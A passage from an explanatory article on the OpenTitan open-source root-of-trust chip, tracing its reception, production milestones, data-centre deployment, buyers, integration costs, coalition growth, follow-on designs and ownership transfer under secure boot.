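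In lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC joins OpenTitan coalition as an official security testing partner* (2026), chief executive Javier Orensanz Martinez said that transparency reaches its full potential only with "ruthless, independent testing". Fraunhofer AISEC has the expertise for this, but it now belongs to the coalition whose chip it tested. Fraunhofer AISEC's laboratory site is certified at EAL 7, the highest Common Criteria level. That rating does not apply to the chip, and lowRISC describes high-assurance certification of the chip as an aim.

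The partners say the evaluation led to several hardening measures, which suggests that it found real weaknesses. But Fraunhofer AISEC did not disclose which attacks succeeded, how much effort they took, or which changes will have to wait for a new version of the chip. Other laboratories can run the open tests on their own samples, but they have no published measurements from this evaluation to compare with theirs.

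## How the launch was received, and what became of its promises

Much of the press coverage in November 2019 closely followed the two announcements. VentureBeat and Duo, for example, described Google's Titan, named the partners and explained that the new design would be open. Wired was more sceptical and doubted that anyone would manufacture the chip. It noted that the fabrication layers would stay closed and that a company could integrate a sound design badly. It also expected competition from Microsoft, but thought chipmakers might save on licence fees.

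A week after the launch, Data Center Knowledge (2019) predicted that the project could make chips cheaper and more secure, but that this would take a while. It also called OpenTitan Google's "new computer chip", although no chip had been made yet. Catwell (2019), in *Google launches open-source secure chip design project called OpenTitan*, thought it was not yet clear how secure the design would be.

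Jatin Kataria of the security company Red Balloon, discussing a hypothetical open chip rather than OpenTitan itself, called the idea a great step forward but expected attackers to turn to whatever parts stayed closed. Nobody has properly tested that prediction on OpenTitan. The eight flaws that AI agents found in 2026 were all in open code, but the agents had only open code to search.

### From a design to a Chromebook

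Wired's main doubt was whether anyone would make the chip. Nuvoton had said on launch day that it planned to deliver OpenTitan chips, and it did, but the first took more than six years to reach shops.

| Date | Milestone | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Tapeout | The partners sent the first complete design to a factory |
| February 2024 | "Commercial availability" | The partners had working, validated chips, and customers could get samples through an early-access programme |
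| February 2025 | Start of production | Nuvoton had begun making the version for finished products, with larger volumes due that spring |
| March 2026 | First products | Chromebooks with the chip were on sale |
| Planned for 2026 | Google's data centres | Google was still preparing the chip for its servers in March |

In February 2024, lowRISC announced a milestone for OpenTitan in *OpenTitan® Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024), and the University of Cambridge congratulated the partners on the "first commercial quality open-source chip in the world". "Quality" referred to the standard of design and testing, but no product contained the chip yet, and Google later described that year's chips as engineering samples.

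After Chromebooks with OpenTitan chips appeared, a former lowRISC engineer who had spent about five years on the project commented on Hacker News. The engineer wrote that other open-source chips existed, but that this was probably the first with completely open RTL to reach a major high-volume use.

The partners had been working for a little over 18 months at the launch, and Google announced the Chromebooks 76 months after it. The launch therefore came about a fifth of the way from the start of work to the first Chromebooks. If Bradbury and Hopper's "mid-point" remark referred to the time needed to deliver a product, one should have appeared around the middle of 2021. They may have been thinking only of the design, and neither launch announcement gave a delivery date, so the project did not break a promise.

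The partners later set dates and met some of them. In May 2024, Nuvoton (2024) promised volume production by 2025, and roughly met that date. In February 2025, Google expected the chip in Chromebooks "shipping later this year" and in data centres shortly afterwards. Google did not announce the Chromebooks until March 2026, when it expected the chip to reach data centres later that year.

### Whether the chip has reached Google's data centres

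Public statements conflict on whether OpenTitan is already in use in Google's data centres. An undated summary on lowRISC's news page by March 2026 described it as "in production for Google Chromebooks and datacentres". That same month, Google wrote that it was still working to bring the chip into its data centres, and lowRISC repeated this in its post about the Chromebooks. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* also places the chip in Chromebooks and "soon" in data centres. Google is the best source on its own servers, and lowRISC's summary may have meant only that Nuvoton was making chips intended for them.

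Later evidence doesn't settle whether Google's servers use OpenTitan. In August 2026, Google Cloud still documented Titan as the root of trust in its machines and mentioned OpenTitan only to direct readers to the project's website. On OpenTitan's *Partners & Contributors* page, Google's Cyrus Stoller calls OpenTitan "the basis of Google's hardware security posture" but does not specify which machines contain it. By late November, according to lowRISC's project page, Nuvoton's chips were in "several Google products and services". That could include data centres, but Google had not clearly confirmed that its servers were using the chips.

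### Who else can buy one

OpenTitan was launched as a design for any vendor's products, but so far its main customer is Google, which started the project. When Nuvoton announced the Chromebook chip in May 2024, its vice president Erez Naory said it would go to "Google products and the open market". But lowRISC says on its project page that the existing chips "are not open-market parts". Another company may be able to negotiate a supply, but it cannot order the chip from a catalogue.

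Nuvoton has continued to prepare for other customers. In September 2026 it announced that it was working with Antmicro, which makes open-source engineering tools, to simulate its OpenTitan chip, the NPCR1. Developers can use the simulator to write and test software without the chip. A second supplier may follow, since lowRISC announced that Realtek, a large Taiwanese chipmaker, joined the project in June 2026 to develop stand-alone OpenTitan chips.

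Certification matters to many of these buyers, and G+D had made it a goal in 2019. According to Antmicro (2026), the NPCR1 is "targeting" two certifications. One is FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, at level 1 overall and level 3 for physical security. The other is Common Criteria, under requirements written for security chips. In July and August, lowRISC already referred to "security certified" designs in its standard description of OpenTitan. The September wording is more specific about this chip and describes certification as a goal.

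### Cost and integration

Wired was right that companies could save on licence fees, because the Apache licence makes the design free. Companies still have to pay for the closed components and for laboratory certification. Google and Nuvoton have not published a price for the chip in their announcements, so outsiders cannot yet compare its price with that of a closed equivalent.

Wired's concern about integration has also proved reasonable. lowRISC warns on its project page that designing a chip around OpenTitan "requires significant security expertise". In 2024, *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* reported that no open-source root of trust for building into a larger chip was ready for manufacture, although lowRISC was working on Darjeeling, an OpenTitan design for that purpose. The paper therefore adapted Earl Grey, the stand-alone design, adding other ways to start up and speeding up data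 transfer between memory and the cryptographic circuits. This work needed no one's permission, but few product teams could spare the time for it.

lowRISC now offers help with this work to paying members. As lowRISC explained in January 2026, companies that built the first OpenTitan chips had produced integration guides, tools, checklists and Common Criteria documents that were never public. It packaged this material for members and introduced cheaper membership tiers, with free membership for universities and other non-profit organisations. Members in the top tier also hear about security problems before the project has fixed them. A company that uses the free design without joining may therefore learn of a flaw later than its competitors do, and it has to work out for itself some of the steps where mistakes are most likely.

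### A larger coalition

At the launch, Rizzo told Computerworld that he expected the list of partners to grow significantly. By February 2024, Winbond, Seagate, Rivos and zeroRISC had joined. Two already had close ties to the project, since Winbond is an affiliate of Nuvoton and Rizzo had founded zeroRISC in April 2023 after leading OpenTitan at Google. Seagate, which makes disk drives, and Rivos, which designs server chips, are better evidence that the project was attracting new companies.

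The OpenTitan coalition grew faster in 2026, once there was a product. Cadence and Real Intent, which make chip-design software, joined in May as tools partners. Fraunhofer AISEC became the security testing partner in June, and the firmware company AMI joined in July, as lowRISC announced in *AMI Joins OpenTitan Coalition to Enable New Use Cases and Applications* (2026). Tampere University in Finland joined to study topics including how to build OpenTitan into larger chips. Andy Hopper, who had co-written lowRISC's launch announcement, stepped down as its chair, and lowRISC named Andrew Wallace to succeed him.

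Google's counts show how much the development effort grew:

| | Launch, November 2019 | February 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 2,500 | over 24,200 | over 29,200 |
| Contributors | 48 (implied by later figures) | 176 | over 275 |

These figures are approximate. In January 2026 lowRISC reported a total of 22,000 commits, fewer than Google had reported almost a year earlier, so the two organisations probably count differently. Both counts indicate a large and active project, but a commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a new circuit.

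lowRISC controls who may contribute to OpenTitan, because a chipmaker could later be sued over code that belongs to someone else. Most contributions come from members and academics. The arrangement has worked well for researchers. A former lowRISC engineer recalled that academics' findings could still go into the first generation of chips, whereas most companies keep such designs secret.

### Caliptra, Darjeeling and Peppermint

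In 2019 lowRISC had also hoped that OpenTitan would produce a library of reusable circuits. The best evidence of success is Caliptra, an open root of trust that chipmakers build into large data-centre processors. Google reported in 2026 that Caliptra was adapting circuits first developed for OpenTitan. Microsoft, which Wired had expected to be a competitor, founded Caliptra together with Google, AMD and Nvidia. Reuse lets Caliptra benefit from OpenTitan's testing, but a flaw in a shared circuit can end up in both.

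Darjeeling, the OpenTitan design for use inside larger chips, took longer than planned. In February 2024, zeroRISC (2024) expected a production release of the design that year. According to OpenTitan's timeline, Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had securely provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling, which means it had loaded the chip's first keys and identity. lowRISC says Rivos uses the design in its production server chips. Chai, another design from the 2024 plans, was meant to work with secure external flash memory, but it is not among the designs listed on lowRISC's project page.

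lowRISC introduced Peppermint in *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026). Peppermint is for wearables, microcontrollers and small connected devices, where a full security chip would take too much space or power. It would sit inside the device's main chip and sleep most of the time, waking to check start-up code, install updates or do cryptographic work. Sesame AI, a company developing smart glasses, has endorsed the plan. lowRISC lists Peppermint as "currently available", but it schedules the design work for the second half of 2026 and the end of testing for the first half of 2027.

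The partners are also working on Earl Grey 2, a replacement for the chip in the Chromebooks. The first Earl Grey can already check start-up code with SLH-DSA, a type of signature meant to withstand quantum computers. According to lowRISC (2026), the new version will support more such algorithms and add CHERI, a hardware protection that stops a program from reading or writing memory outside the areas it may use. Microsoft had earlier built a version of OpenTitan's Ibex processor with this kind of protection. The partners plan to keep developing the design in public until mid-2027.

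### Who decides which code the chip accepts

Access to a chip's design does not give owners control over their devices. A Chromebook buyer can find and fix a mistake in OpenTitan's source code, but the chip will reject the fix unless someone with the right private key signs it. Secure boot, which can protect a machine from thieves and spies, can also stop its owner from installing different software.

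OpenTitan's security model has included ownership transfer since the project's first year. The "owner" is whoever holds the keys for the software that runs after the chip's first start-up stages. When ownership changes, the chip accepts software signed with the new owner's keys and stops relying on the old ones. A company that buys used servers, for instance, could put its own software on their security chips. Nuvoton's NPCR1 supports the feature. In March 2026 Google promoted it as a way to avoid co-signing, in which both the chip's supplier and the customer have to approve each update. Without co-signing, customers can fix their software when they choose.

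The new owner has only partial control. The boot ROM still checks the next stage with the silicon creator's keys, and only a company that manufactures its own version of the chip can choose those keys. The current owner also has to authorise the transfer, or a thief could use it to take over a stolen machine. On a laptop, the owner in this technical sense may be the manufacturer or Google rather than the buyer, and Google did not say in its announcement whether Chromebook buyers can take ownership of the chip. Even if they could, the laptop's main processor might have its own signature checks, which they could not change with OpenTitan's keys.
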